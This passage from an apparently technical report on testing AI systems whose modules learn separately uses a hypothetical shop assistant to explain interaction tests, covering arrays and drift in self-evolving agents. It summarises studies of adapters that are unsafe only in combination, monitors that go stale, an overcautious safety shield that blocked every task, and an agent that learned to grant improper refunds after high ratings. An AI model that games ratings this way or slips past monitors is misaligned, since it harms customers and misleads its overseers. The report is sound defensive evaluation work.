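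Halving may help so much partly because, in the expansion, it halves the slope terms but cuts the interaction to a quarter. The data can't separate these two effects. Interaction also doesn't explain all of the damage, since three of the six pairings of one adapter with one benchmark that the team tested showed harm with no other adapter present.

The adapters' names were a poor guide to their effects. When the team searched for the best strength for each adapter, they got −0.5 for the maths adapter, so subtracting it gave better results on maths problems than adding it. That setting did not beat uniform halving on the full tests. On Mistral, a maths adapter improved the same benchmark by 2.9 points. A reviewer who assumes that a module called "maths" helps with maths on every base model could mistake a harmful module for a helpful one.

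Two safety updates can also conflict. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model. One copy learned to grade medical requests on four levels of harm, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests that use tricks to get past a model's safeguards. The first chose the correct level 77% of the time, and the second refused 88% of such requests. The team then merged the two copies using four standard methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the harmful requests, but none graded more than 12.9% of the medical requests correctly, which is worse than guessing.

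The two updates were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they were not changing the weights in opposite directions. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the poor grading to the difference in the updates' sizes. The refusal update was four to five times as large in every layer, so merging methods that keep the largest changes will mostly keep the refusal update. To test this explanation, they retrained the refuser on as little data as the grader had used, which shrank its update. Grading still stayed at 10.5% or below with three of the four merging methods. The fourth, which drops changes at random before combining the rest, raised grading to 20%, but refusal fell to 29%.

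Size therefore seems to explain only part of the collapse. Merging at equal weights also halves the strength of the grading update, which might cause some of the collapse even without the refusal update. Comparing the merge with a model that has only the half-strength grading update would show how much of the loss comes from interaction between the two updates. The study also covers only one small model and one pair of tasks.

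An approver who checked only the refusal rate would have accepted all four merged models from the main experiment. A support assistant with this fault would still block obvious abuses, but it could no longer tell a worrying request from a mild one and would pass the wrong cases to staff.

Other combinations improve safety, so the effect of merging depends on which models are merged. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a fine-tuned model with its own earlier, safety-trained version reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task. Merging with a still earlier version had the opposite effect in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), which mixed the original base weights, from before instruction training, back into two models. Scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base model's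 level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. A test of capabilities alone would have missed this change, because hazardous knowledge is a capability (something a model can do), while toxic language reflects a propensity (something it tends to do).

Adding a separate safety adapter can also reduce the harmful replies a task adapter causes, but it can make the model refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous. *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025) measures both effects and finds a reasonable balance at a weight of 0.3 for the safety adapter and 0.7 for the task adapter. The method in *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) first removes the components of the safety adapter that interfere with the user's adapter. It scored 8.4 for harmfulness and 77.5 for task accuracy, against 18.0 and 63.3 for an older method, SafeLoRA. The comparison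 somewhat favours the new method because that method also trains the user's adapter to keep harmful content low from the start.

Merged models can fail in ways that counting refusals won't catch. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes replies from simple merges that open with a refusal but then give partial help. Toxicity classifiers often scored these replies below the failure threshold. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a merged model's safety may vary with its capability, so evaluators need more than an average score. Deliberate combinations are also a risk, since *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports adapters that are harmless alone but unsafe together.

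### One part's output becomes another part's training data

Some effects of an update appear weeks later, because the update changes the data that other parts learn from. The support assistant's product-knowledge adapter learns partly from staff answers to cases that the assistant passes to them. Suppose a new refusal module is more confident about warranty questions and passes half as many to staff, most of them about unusual cases. At its next weekly training, the adapter trains on few ordinary warranty questions and may start applying the answers for unusual cases to ordinary ones.

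The usual tests would not connect this fault with the refusal module, because the module passed its own test and the adapter's training ran normally. The inventory's dependency table lists the previously undeclared consumer of the module's output, so staff know to compare the number and type of cases passed on before and after a change to the module.

A change in one part can also affect the others through customers. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system's answers affect what people ask next, and that an agent partly chooses its own inputs when it decides which tool to call. They expect such systems to be harder to evaluate than systems whose inputs come from a stable source. The section on joint learning covers what happens when these effects feed back over many rounds.

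There is less evidence for this route than for routing or merging. Gong and colleagues cite studies showing that one model can pass traits to another through generated data. This makes the mechanism plausible, but the studies do not show two modules of one working product harming each other this way.

### A monitor tuned to the old system goes stale

Operators set up monitors using examples from the system they are about to release. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious steps. As the model learns, such a monitor may flag inputs the model now handles correctly and miss new kinds of failure as the model's reasoning changes. The researchers add that monitors share the main weakness of pre-release tests, because both rely on the system staying the same. A monitor is therefore likely to fail at the same time as the test results it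 was meant to back up.

Suppose the shop's refusal module blocks any draft with a risk score above 0.8. With the old product-knowledge adapter, drafts that promised an improper refund scored about 0.9. The new adapter words the same promise more cautiously, so these drafts score 0.75 and reach the customer, although nobody has changed the module or its threshold.

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue this point without an experiment. Qin and colleagues' robot study has a related result, although its guard fitted the system badly from the start. They built a safety shield that screened each of the robot's actions. It removed 98% to 100% of rule violations on five of six tasks, but the robot completed no tasks at all. The team had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace, and the shield discarded the robot's whole action on at least 75% of steps. Because they scored the shield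 only on violations, it still got nearly full marks. An outdated monitor that has become too cautious would score just as well on that measure, and the shop would notice the problem only if it also counted how many customers got what they needed.

### When a single update has broad effects

Surprising side effects can also arise within a single model, without any interaction between modules. When researchers fine-tuned models on specific misaligned behaviours, the models then behaved badly in much broader contexts, a result known as emergent misalignment. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite it as a case of "propensity cross-contamination", in which training one tendency shifts others that seem unrelated.

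This result supports the claim that training on a narrow set of examples can change behaviour far outside that set. People sometimes use it to argue that modular systems are unpredictable, but it involved only one update to one model, so there was no second change for the update to interact with. In the expansion, the effect belongs to the terms that involve only Δa.

In the Gemma study, before any merging, training the grader cut the share of tricky harmful requests it refused from 28.7% to 0.8%, probably because it had learned to answer with a harm grade. Training the refuser also cut the share of harmless requests it answered from 92.9% to 73.8%.

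The distinction affects which test would find the problem. A team can catch a broad effect by testing the updated part in the otherwise unchanged system, as long as the test covers behaviours the training did not target. Such a test would have missed the failed refusal in the detector example, however many behaviours it covered, because that failure occurs only when both updates are present.

### What isolation does achieve

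Keeping updates apart reduces forgetting. Zhang and colleagues trained an adapter on safety examples and then on language understanding, maths or code. An ordinary LoRA adapter lost much of its safety behaviour, and it lost the most after training on language understanding, which had about 170,000 examples.

Their sparse design limits the damage by restricting which weights each task may change. The method does a trial run on the task to find the 10% of trainable weights that move most, then resets the adapter and trains only those weights. The sets for different tasks overlapped by about 1% on average, although the method does not require them to differ. This version preserved refusals best, and after the later training it did better than a dense adapter trained on safety alone.

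The drawback of this protection was that the sparse version generally learned the new tasks less well than the dense one. Each experiment also added only one new task after the safety training, whereas a released system might be updated every week for a year. Still, the result is direct evidence for part of what designers hope to gain from separate parameters, which is that later training can't overwrite a skill if it can't reach the weights that hold it.

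Isolation also makes faults easier to trace. Qin and colleagues keep their robot's decision layer fixed so that any change in behaviour can only come from a change of module version. The shop could likewise keep the router and refusal module fixed while it releases a new adapter. If it releases an adapter and a router in the same week, faults become harder to trace, because a fault may occur only when both are present, and undoing either release would make it disappear.

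## Testing combinations of old and new parts before release

Before the shop releases two retrained parts, it can find out whether they cause problems together by testing every combination of their old and new versions. This works for parts with saved versions that testers can load and keep unchanged, so the shop switches learning off during the test. The next section covers methods for parts that change during testing.

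### The four-cell test

Suppose the shop has retrained the product-knowledge adapter and the refusal module, and it worries about unsafe responses, such as instructions for running a microwave oven with the door open. Testers send the same prompts to four system versions and count the unsafe responses. The rates here are invented.

| Product-knowledge adapter | Refusal module | Unsafe responses |
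|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 1% |
| New | Old | 1.5% |
| Old | New | 2% |
| New | New | 6% |

The new adapter alone adds 0.5 percentage points and the new refusal module alone adds 1 point. If the effects simply added up, the two new parts together would give 2.5%. The real rate is 6%, and the interaction formula gives the difference:

interaction = both new − new adapter only − new refusal module only + both old

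= 6 − 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 3.5 percentage points

With a pass mark of 3%, both updates would pass separate tests, as in the detector and router example.

The four versions must differ only in the two parts under test, so the base model, the other parts, the customer notes, the harness and the scoring method all stay the same. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, follows this rule. It runs three different agent models but uses the same model to manage memory throughout, so a difference in scores can't come from a change in how the system stores information.

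Some researchers have tested whole systems this way. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) compares two systems, each under two base models. Five people rated the outputs without knowing which combination had produced them, but there were only 12 outputs, far too few to measure a rare failure. In every combination, the components that wrote and judged the answers also ran on the same model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two roles. *EO-Agents* (2026) separates these effects in a pipeline that proposes research ideas about Earth observation, using one agent to filter, one to generate and one to judge. The study tests all eight ways of assigning one of two models to each role, then estimates the effect of each role and of each pair of roles.

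### How many trials an interaction needs

Each of the four rates is an estimate, and the errors in all four carry over into the interaction. If p is the rate in a cell and each cell has n independent trials, the standard error is

standard error = √( sum over the four cells of p(1 − p) / n )

With 1,000 trials per cell, the standard error is about 1.0 point, so an estimated interaction of 3.5 points has a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 5.5, which excludes zero. With 200 trials per cell, the standard error is about 2.2 points and the interval runs from about −0.9 to 7.9, so the interaction can't be distinguished from chance. A test with 200 trials per cell would miss a true interaction of 3.5 points about two times in three.

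The shop should not record the smaller test as a pass. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026), an independent researcher, proposes three verdicts for tests of AI agents: pass, fail, and inconclusive when there are too few trials to separate a real change from noise. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. Halving the size of the effect roughly quadruples the number of trials required. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple before-and-after difference takes about four times as many trials in total, if success rates are similar in every combination tested.

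The cost depends on the agent. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so the shop's 4,000 trials would cost $20,000 to $60,000. But Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each, and at that price the shop's test would cost about $120. Testers can also use the sequential probability ratio test, which lets them stop early once the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj reports that it cut the number of trials by 78%.

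The shop may also save on testing by comparing how the agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. Bhardwaj condenses each run's record of tool calls and steps into a short list of numbers, and reports that this detected changes 86% of the time in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. But a different sequence of tool calls is not necessarily worse, so the shop would still need to check whether customers got safe answers.

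The 1,000 trials should use 1,000 different prompts. Running 20 prompts 50 times each mostly measures performance on those 20 prompts, and the formula would overstate the result's precision. Sending the same varied set to all four versions usually helps, because a difficult prompt is difficult for every version and some of its effect cancels out. The analysis then has to use the paired results instead of the formula above.

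Even the 200-trial test would give the shop reason to delay the release, because the rate with both new parts is 5 points above the old rate, with a standard error of about 1.8. The shop would also learn from the interaction that going back to the old version of either part would remove most of the problem, which is useful if it needs one of the updates urgently.

### Differences and ratios

Whether two parts interact depends partly on the scale of measurement. On a ratio scale, the new adapter multiplies the unsafe rate by 1.5 and the new refusal module multiplies it by 2. Together they should give 3%. The real rate is 6%, so

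interaction ratio = (6 × 1) / (1.5 × 2) = 2

Both scales show an interaction here, but they can disagree. If the rate with both new parts were 3%, the ratio would be 1, meaning no interaction, while the difference formula would still give 0.5 percentage points. If the rate were 2.5%, the difference would be zero, meaning no interaction on that scale, but the ratio would be about 0.83.

Comparing rates as ratios helps find the cause of failures in this pair, because an unsafe response reaches the customer when the model drafts one and the refusal module misses it. If the new adapter makes unsafe drafts 1.5 times as common, and the new module misses twice the share of unsafe drafts from either adapter, the rate of unsafe responses triples to 3% even though neither update has changed how the other part works. A rate of 6% would suggest that the new module is especially bad at judging the new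 adapter's drafts.

However, the ratio is much less certain than the difference. With 1,000 trials per cell, its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.1, so the test shows that the effects aren't additive but doesn't confirm the explanation. To check the explanation, the shop could save unsafe drafts from both adapters and give them to both refusal modules.

The difference matters more for the release decision because it gives the number of extra unsafe responses. The shop should choose the scale before it sees the results, or it may pick whichever scale makes the interaction disappear.

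### Covering every pair in six runs

Five parts with two versions each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testing each combination on 1,000 prompts takes 32,000 trials, and every added part doubles the number of combinations. Software testers faced the same problem with programs that had to work with many combinations of operating system, browser and database. They solved it with the covering array, a table of test runs in which every combination of settings for any t factors appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength.

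For the support assistant, an array of strength two needs only six runs. For user memory, "old" and "new" mean two saved sets of notes for the same test customers.

| Run | User memory | Product-knowledge adapter | Tool-use adapter | Router | Refusal module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | Old | Old | Old |
| 2 | New | New | New | New | New |
| 3 | New | New | New | Old | Old |
| 4 | New | Old | Old | New | New |
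| 5 | Old | New | Old | New | Old |
| 6 | Old | Old | New | Old | New |

The table has to cover 40 settings, four for each of the ten pairs of parts. Run 1 covers old-old for all ten pairs, and run 2 covers new-new. In runs 3 to 6, each part is new exactly twice, and no two parts are new in the same two runs. Every pair therefore has a run where the first part is new and the second is old, and another where the reverse holds, which covers the remaining 20 settings.

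The most thorough guide to the method is *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also provides free software for building the arrays. The guide gives a different six-run array for five two-valued settings. That array includes the version with every setting at 0 but not the one with every setting at 1, so a team using it would have to add a run for the assistant it planned to release.

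Covering combinations of more settings takes more runs. In Kuhn and Kacker's example with five two-valued settings, 13 runs cover every combination of three settings and 16 cover every combination of four, which is half of the 32 runs needed to test everything. Testing this way saves far more runs when there are many settings. With 34 two-valued settings there are about 17 billion combinations, but 33 runs cover every combination of three. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of settings, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number of settings in each combination covered. Adding versions of each part therefore increases the number of runs much more than adding parts does.

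Some combinations can't run. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a phone whose personal adapter attaches to particular layers of its language model. The replacement model has fewer layers, and most of them are of a different type, so the old adapter has nowhere to attach. Testers call a rule that excludes such combinations a constraint. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which constraints remove two of 36 combinations. Testers can't simply delete an impossible run from the test table, because it may be the only run that covers some pair of parts that can work together. They have to generate a new table that takes the constraint into account.

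### What real software faults suggest

Covering arrays are useful only if most failures depend on a few factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, researchers at NIST and NASA, checked this in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) by analysing 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and comparing them with earlier studies. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 93% of the faults in the NASA system, 97% in medical devices, 76% in a web browser and 70% in a web server. No fault in these studies needed more than six conditions.

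Testing pairs of factors finds many faults, but Kuhn and colleagues warn that it may miss 10% to 40% of them or more, which they consider too many for critical software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, and adds that even this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. The records also had gaps, as only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure.

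These figures may not apply to learned parts. The numbers may be low because ordinary programs make decisions in explicit branches, and few branches involve many variables. In avionics code that Kuhn and colleagues examined, 94% of branching expressions contained only one or two variables. A neural network instead spreads its computation over many weights, so nothing comparable limits how many learned parts can jointly affect an answer.

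The 2004 study also required factors with a small set of distinct values and behaviour that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. The value "new adapter" will mean a different adapter next week, and a customer's notes depend on a long sequence of conversations. In ordinary software, *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* finds that bugs with indirect causes, which are generally harder to reproduce, tend to involve more factors. Many failures of a learning assistant would probably have indirect causes too.

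The six-run array is still a good first screen. But the shop has no basis for claiming that a clean result rules out 70% or 97% of its possible faults, because nobody has collected comparable records for systems whose parts learn separately.

### Combinatorial tests of AI systems

Most recent work that uses covering arrays to test AI applies them to a model's inputs. *TestifAI* (2026) considers combinations of disturbances to an input. It notes that the method assumes most failures involve few factors, and that covering combinations doesn't predict what happens when more disturbances occur together. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that covers combinations of artificial neurons, and warns that this method may require a lot of computation for large models.

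Tests can have high coverage and still miss faults. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, cites evidence that activating more neurons in testing doesn't reliably find more defects. It therefore judges a small set of tests by the failures they reveal, and uses results from the complete set to see what the small one missed. The shop could do this once, by running all 32 versions at a major release and checking whether the six-run array would have caught the same problems.

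*M³-Test* also shows that the coverage guarantee depends on how testers define the factors. They can treat a change to an image as one factor, or treat the kind of change and its severity as two. Using two factors makes the array smaller, but an array of the same strength then guarantees less coverage. If the shop treated an adapter's version and its strength as separate factors, an array of strength two would no longer guarantee that each version is tested at each strength with the new refusal module.

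*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to the shop's problem by testing all 32 subsets of five agent components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Most of the components are blocks of instructions in a prompt, and no weights change. One set of results is for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several articles. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1. The last row of this table applies the four-cell formula to these scores.

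| Added to tool use | First run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Both | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Interaction | +0.126 | +0.045 |

In the first run, each addition causes clear damage alone, but the two together cause very little. The average interaction over ten runs with different random seeds is almost two-thirds smaller than in the first run, so a team that tested only once would have greatly overestimated it.

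Liu also reports a possible three-way interaction in the first run, where structured reasoning and reflection seemed to help each other only when tool use was present. An array that covers only pairs could miss it. However, the evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the effect runs from 0.004 to 0.352, and versions without tool use lacked the command for submitting an answer, so they scored close to zero whatever else they contained.

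Across all 32 subsets of the five components, a simple model with one fixed effect per component explained 91.6% of the variation in scores. Adding terms for the ten pairs of components made predictions for left-out subsets worse. Liu concludes that developers can assess each component's value independently, but this goes too far for a safety decision because a good overall fit can hide one bad combination. Tool use had by far the largest effect, so any model that estimates that effect accurately will fit well overall. On the GSM8K maths benchmark, accuracy was 22% with tool use alone, 43% with structured reasoning and reflection added, and 24% with all five components.

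Separate tests are enough for some systems. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) shows that choosing the best language model for each module separately gives the best whole system if two conditions hold. The ranking of models for a module must stay the same whichever models the other modules use, and improving one module must never make another worse. In the shop's four-cell result, the second condition fails if the new adapter is better on its own but causes the refusal module to miss more. The shop can't assume either condition holds without testing some combinations.

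### From a suspect pair to a cause

A covering array can show that a problem exists without showing which parts cause it. Suppose run 2, with all five new parts, produces 6% unsafe responses and the other five runs produce 2% or less. Eight of the ten pairs of new parts also appear in a run that passed. The remaining two are the product-knowledge adapter with the refusal module, and the tool-use adapter with the router. Either pair could be the cause, and so could any of the 14 larger combinations that appear only in run 2.

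Six runs are too few to calculate which pair is responsible, because a model with a starting rate, five separate effects and ten pair interactions has 16 unknowns. The shop needs to test all four combinations of old and new for each suspect pair, keeping the other three parts old. Both tests can share run 1, so they need six more system versions. If neither pair reproduces the problem, the cause involves more than two parts or depends on the versions of the other three parts.

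Kuhn and colleagues narrow the search in the same way, by removing every combination that also appears in a passing test. Their method assumes that the program always behaves the same way for a given input. A language model may pass a test by luck, so a passing run makes a combination less likely to be the cause of a failure but doesn't rule it out.

One part of a system can also hide a fault in another. In one of Kuhn and colleagues' examples, a faulty line of code runs when two conditions are true, unless an earlier line has already returned an answer. The faulty pair therefore appears in both passing and failing tests, and the analysis points to two sets of three conditions instead. In the support assistant, an overcautious refusal module could hide a bad adapter by blocking nearly everything it produces. Testers should therefore read the adapter's drafts as well as the replies that reach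 customers.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends replacing a model's varying output with a fixed one when testing how other components respond to it. Giving both refusal modules the same saved drafts removes chance differences in what the model wrote. But if every component is replaced by a recording, the test no longer shows whether the components work together, so the shop should finish with live runs of the whole assistant.

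### Swaps, removals and rollbacks

A swap test replaces one part of a system and keeps the rest unchanged, to check whether the existing parts will still work well with the new one. *ReLoRA* (2026) attached old adapters to updated versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and every pair did worse than the original adapter on its original model.

Replacing one part can also change which option is best for another. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) tests memory systems for agents that answer questions about building designs. It kept the stored memories unchanged and replaced the model that searched them, Grok-4.3, with Gemini-3.5-Flash. Mem0 was the best memory system with Grok, but a plain file was best with Gemini, probably because Gemini searched the memory several times more often. A team that chose its memory system by testing it with one model would have to repeat the comparison when it changed models.

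A removal test removes a part to find out what it contributes. *PublicAgent* (2025) removed one agent at a time from a system that analyses public data, and had the coordinating agent do the missing agent's work. Judges compared the resulting reports with the full system's reports across five models. They preferred the full system in 76% to 100% of comparisons when the analysis agent was missing, and in 79.5% to 98% when the agent that finds data was missing.

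The effect of removing a component depends on which others remain. In Liu's first HotpotQA run, removing reflection from the full set of five components left the score unchanged at 0.210, although adding reflection to a system with only tool use had lowered it from 0.284 to 0.212. If the refusal module and an instruction in the prompt each stop improper refunds, removing either one may change nothing, and a tester could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The shop should remove both together in a test environment where no real refunds are issued.

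The shop should also test the combinations that a rollback would create. If it releases all five new parts and later rolls one back, customers get four new parts and one old one. The six-run array includes none of the five possible combinations of this kind, so without extra tests the shop might first run one during an emergency.

The plan needs one more run to cover customer notes. If the shop restores the four shared parts but keeps the notes written since the release, the old parts will read notes that the new parts helped produce. The shop could restore the old notes as well, but it would lose legitimate information such as a customer's recent complaint. This run and the five rollback versions bring the plan to 12 runs.

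A rollback may also remove a part that other parts have adapted to. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work on agents trained together with a bank of stored skills. An agent can become so specialised to those skills that it does worse if they change and it doesn't. This evidence comes from a related setting, but it suggests that restoring an older part may not be safe, even if that part was safe before.

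### What to measure, and which pairs to test first

Each run should measure what the assistant can do and what it tends to do. For the support assistant, that means at least four results:

- Capability: the share of product and policy questions it answers correctly.
- Refusal: the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers.
- Task completion: the share of orders, returns and refunds it carries out correctly, checked in the shop's records.
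- Monitor accuracy: the share of unsafe drafts the refusal module catches and the share of safe drafts it wrongly blocks.

Testers should keep the underlying scores as well as the pass-or-fail results, and check that the new part was in use. If the router gave the new adapter almost no weight, a good result is little evidence about the adapter. The survey of recursive self-improvement makes a similar point about agents, which can produce a useful change and then fail to apply it.

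An unchanged average can hide many changed answers. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses a compatibility score for this:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose the old and new versions each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the new version misses 60 that the old one got right. Accuracy is the same, but compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, is 840/900, or about 93%. Some of what staff have learned about when to trust the assistant will be out of date. A perfect compatibility score isn't always desirable, because requiring compatibility tends to limit how much an update can improve the system. Calculating the score also requires known correct answers, which the shop has for its returns policy but not for every conversation.

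Measuring all ten pairs with four-cell tests would take 16 system versions, so the shop needs to prioritize. The dependency table from its inventory is the place to start, but it rules out very little because nine of the ten pairs are directly linked while the assistant answers a message. The exception is the router and the refusal module, and even they are linked indirectly, since the router affects the drafts that the module reads.

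The table is more useful if the shop also considers how much harm a failure could do and how often each combination will run. Testers should start with the tool-use adapter and refusal module, which together determine whether the system issues an improper refund. They should test the product-knowledge adapter with the refusal module next, because the adapter changes far more often and a newer version will usually run beside an older refusal module. If money may run out before testing is finished, they should test the release candidate and the most likely rollback versions before the rest.

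If each of the ten tests has a 5% chance of reporting an interaction that isn't there, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The shop should repeat any surprising result on fresh prompts before attributing it to a pair. Repeating the whole procedure for every update raises a similar problem, because each round adds more chances of a false alarm.

### What zero failures in 1,000 trials means

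Suppose the release candidate gives no unsafe responses in 1,000 trials. The failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of a completely clean test is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If the shop handles 50,000 similar conversations a month, a rate of 0.3% would mean 150 unsafe responses. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, the shop would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

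The limit applies only to the system version that testers ran and to prompts like the ones they used. Customers who try to bypass the refusal module will choose unusual prompts, and their success rate could be far higher. The limit also assumes that testers recognise every unsafe response. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises to nearly 0.4%.

Clean results from different versions don't combine into a stronger result for any one of them. If all six runs in the array have no failures in 1,000 trials each, the average failure rate across the six is probably below 0.05%, but the upper limit on the release candidate's own rate is still 0.3%. Four clean cells also don't prove that two parts don't interact. The estimated interaction and its calculated standard error would both be zero, but that standard error is wrong because each cell could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%. With counts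 this low, the shop needs exact binomial methods, larger samples or a continuous measure such as the refusal module's risk score.

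## Testing the system while several parts learn at once

Testers can switch learning off to find out how particular versions of the parts behave together, but this won't show which versions will develop once people use the system. The later versions depend on the order in which the parts learn, how fast each learns and how users react to the answers they get.

### Order, speed and feedback

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order of updates can matter in *ContinualDrive*. They updated planners, the programs that choose a self-driving car's path, on seven groups of driving logs, one at a time. One planner scored 0.823 in simulated driving before the updates. When the team updated only its adapters, it ended at 0.318, or 0.364 with a different random seed. With the groups in reverse order, it ended at 0.776. Reversing the order changed the final score by more than 0.4, compared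 with about 0.05 for changing the seed.

In the run that ended at 0.318, the scores after the first six groups averaged about 0.79, so nearly all the damage came with the last group. Mixing stored examples from earlier groups into the training prevented the collapse, and the planner ended at 0.828 and 0.824 in two runs. With the groups in reverse order, mixing in stored examples made almost no difference (0.786 against 0.776), so a team that tried only that order would have had little reason to do it. The study updated one set of adapters offline, so it is evidence about the order of training material and only suggestive about the order in which separate modules learn.

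The parts' different learning speeds also matter. The support assistant's refusal module is retrained quarterly and its product-knowledge adapter weekly, so most of the drafts the module learns from came from adapter versions the shop has already replaced. A sandbox that speeds everything up can distort this timing. If testers retrain the adapter after every 50 conversations instead of after a week's worth, customers' notes have much less time to build up between versions.

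Tests on recorded data miss the effects of feedback. Li and colleagues scored their planners with an open-loop test, which compares the planned path with the recorded one, and a closed-loop test, in which the planner's choices determine where the car goes next. With a second planner, six of 12 updated versions beat the original in the open-loop test, but all 12 did worse in the closed-loop test.

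A shop that replays old conversations is running an open-loop test, because a recorded customer can't react to a new answer. Gong and colleagues point out that replaying identical tasks isolates the effect of learning, while interactive runs also include the effect of changes in later feedback. The shop needs both kinds of test, and their results may differ.

### Drift in agents that learn from experience

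*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated a customer-service agent, similar to the support assistant, for 100 rounds. The agent stored its actions and customers' ratings of them, while its weights stayed fixed. Every ten rounds, the team gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure precisely how often the agent behaved unsafely, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

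Shao and colleagues also ran before-and-after tests. In one, a coding agent summarised strategies from three rounds of programming tasks and then received harmful coding requests. In another, a search program revised the sequence of steps an agent followed, keeping changes that improved the agent's coding scores. The best sequence generated three answers and chose one. This looked harmless, but it tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

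In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on seven models a memory of harmless web or household tasks, then tested them on harmful tasks. The table shows some of both teams' results.

| Study | What changed | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Memory of coding strategies | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
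| Shao and colleagues | Sequence of steps | Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memory of web tasks | GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memory of web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded | 17% | 23% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memory of household tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Attacks that succeeded | 24.5% | 36.4% |

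In Zhao and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded more often after learning for all seven models on all three benchmarks. Because a longer prompt alone can weaken safety behaviour, the team also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. Attacks on GPT-4o in the web benchmark succeeded 38% of the time with these instructions and 51% of the time with memories it had collected during use. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the change. The memories contained descriptions of how to complete tasks but no examples of when to stop. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but it also made agents refuse harmless tasks.

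When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

The drift followed different patterns. In Shao and colleagues' tests, safety declined gradually as models trained themselves over 200 steps. In Zhao and colleagues' agents, attack success rose early and stayed high, and none of the seven models returned to its starting level. The service agent changed abruptly. The shop should therefore test at regular intervals, but also often at the start and again after unusual events, such as a run of high ratings for refunds.

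*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines agents that write reusable skills. It measures their behaviour while they learn, the skills they write, and their behaviour in a new session. Testing in a new session shows whether a problem persists after the conversation that caused it.

These experiments give direct evidence that learning after release can weaken safety behaviour, although all of them took place in controlled settings. Shao and colleagues studied each kind of change separately, and Zhao and colleagues changed only the memory, so neither team shows what happens when several parts learn together. Gong and colleagues list the safety of combined updates as an open problem.

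### The trajectory sandbox

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way to study trajectories, the paths that a system's capabilities and propensities take as it learns. Testers would run many copies of the system in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions have no outside effects, and follow five steps:

1. Generate long sequences of experience covering many sessions. Testers can write the inputs, use simulated users who react to the answers, or let the system choose its next input.
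2. Give feedback on the answers, using fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections.
3. Let the system learn in every way it will learn after release.
4. At regular intervals, suspend learning and measure capabilities and propensities, using benchmarks and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Then let learning resume.
5. Train a predictive monitor on the results. The monitor takes the system's current state and its upcoming interactions, and forecasts the next measurements along with their uncertainty.

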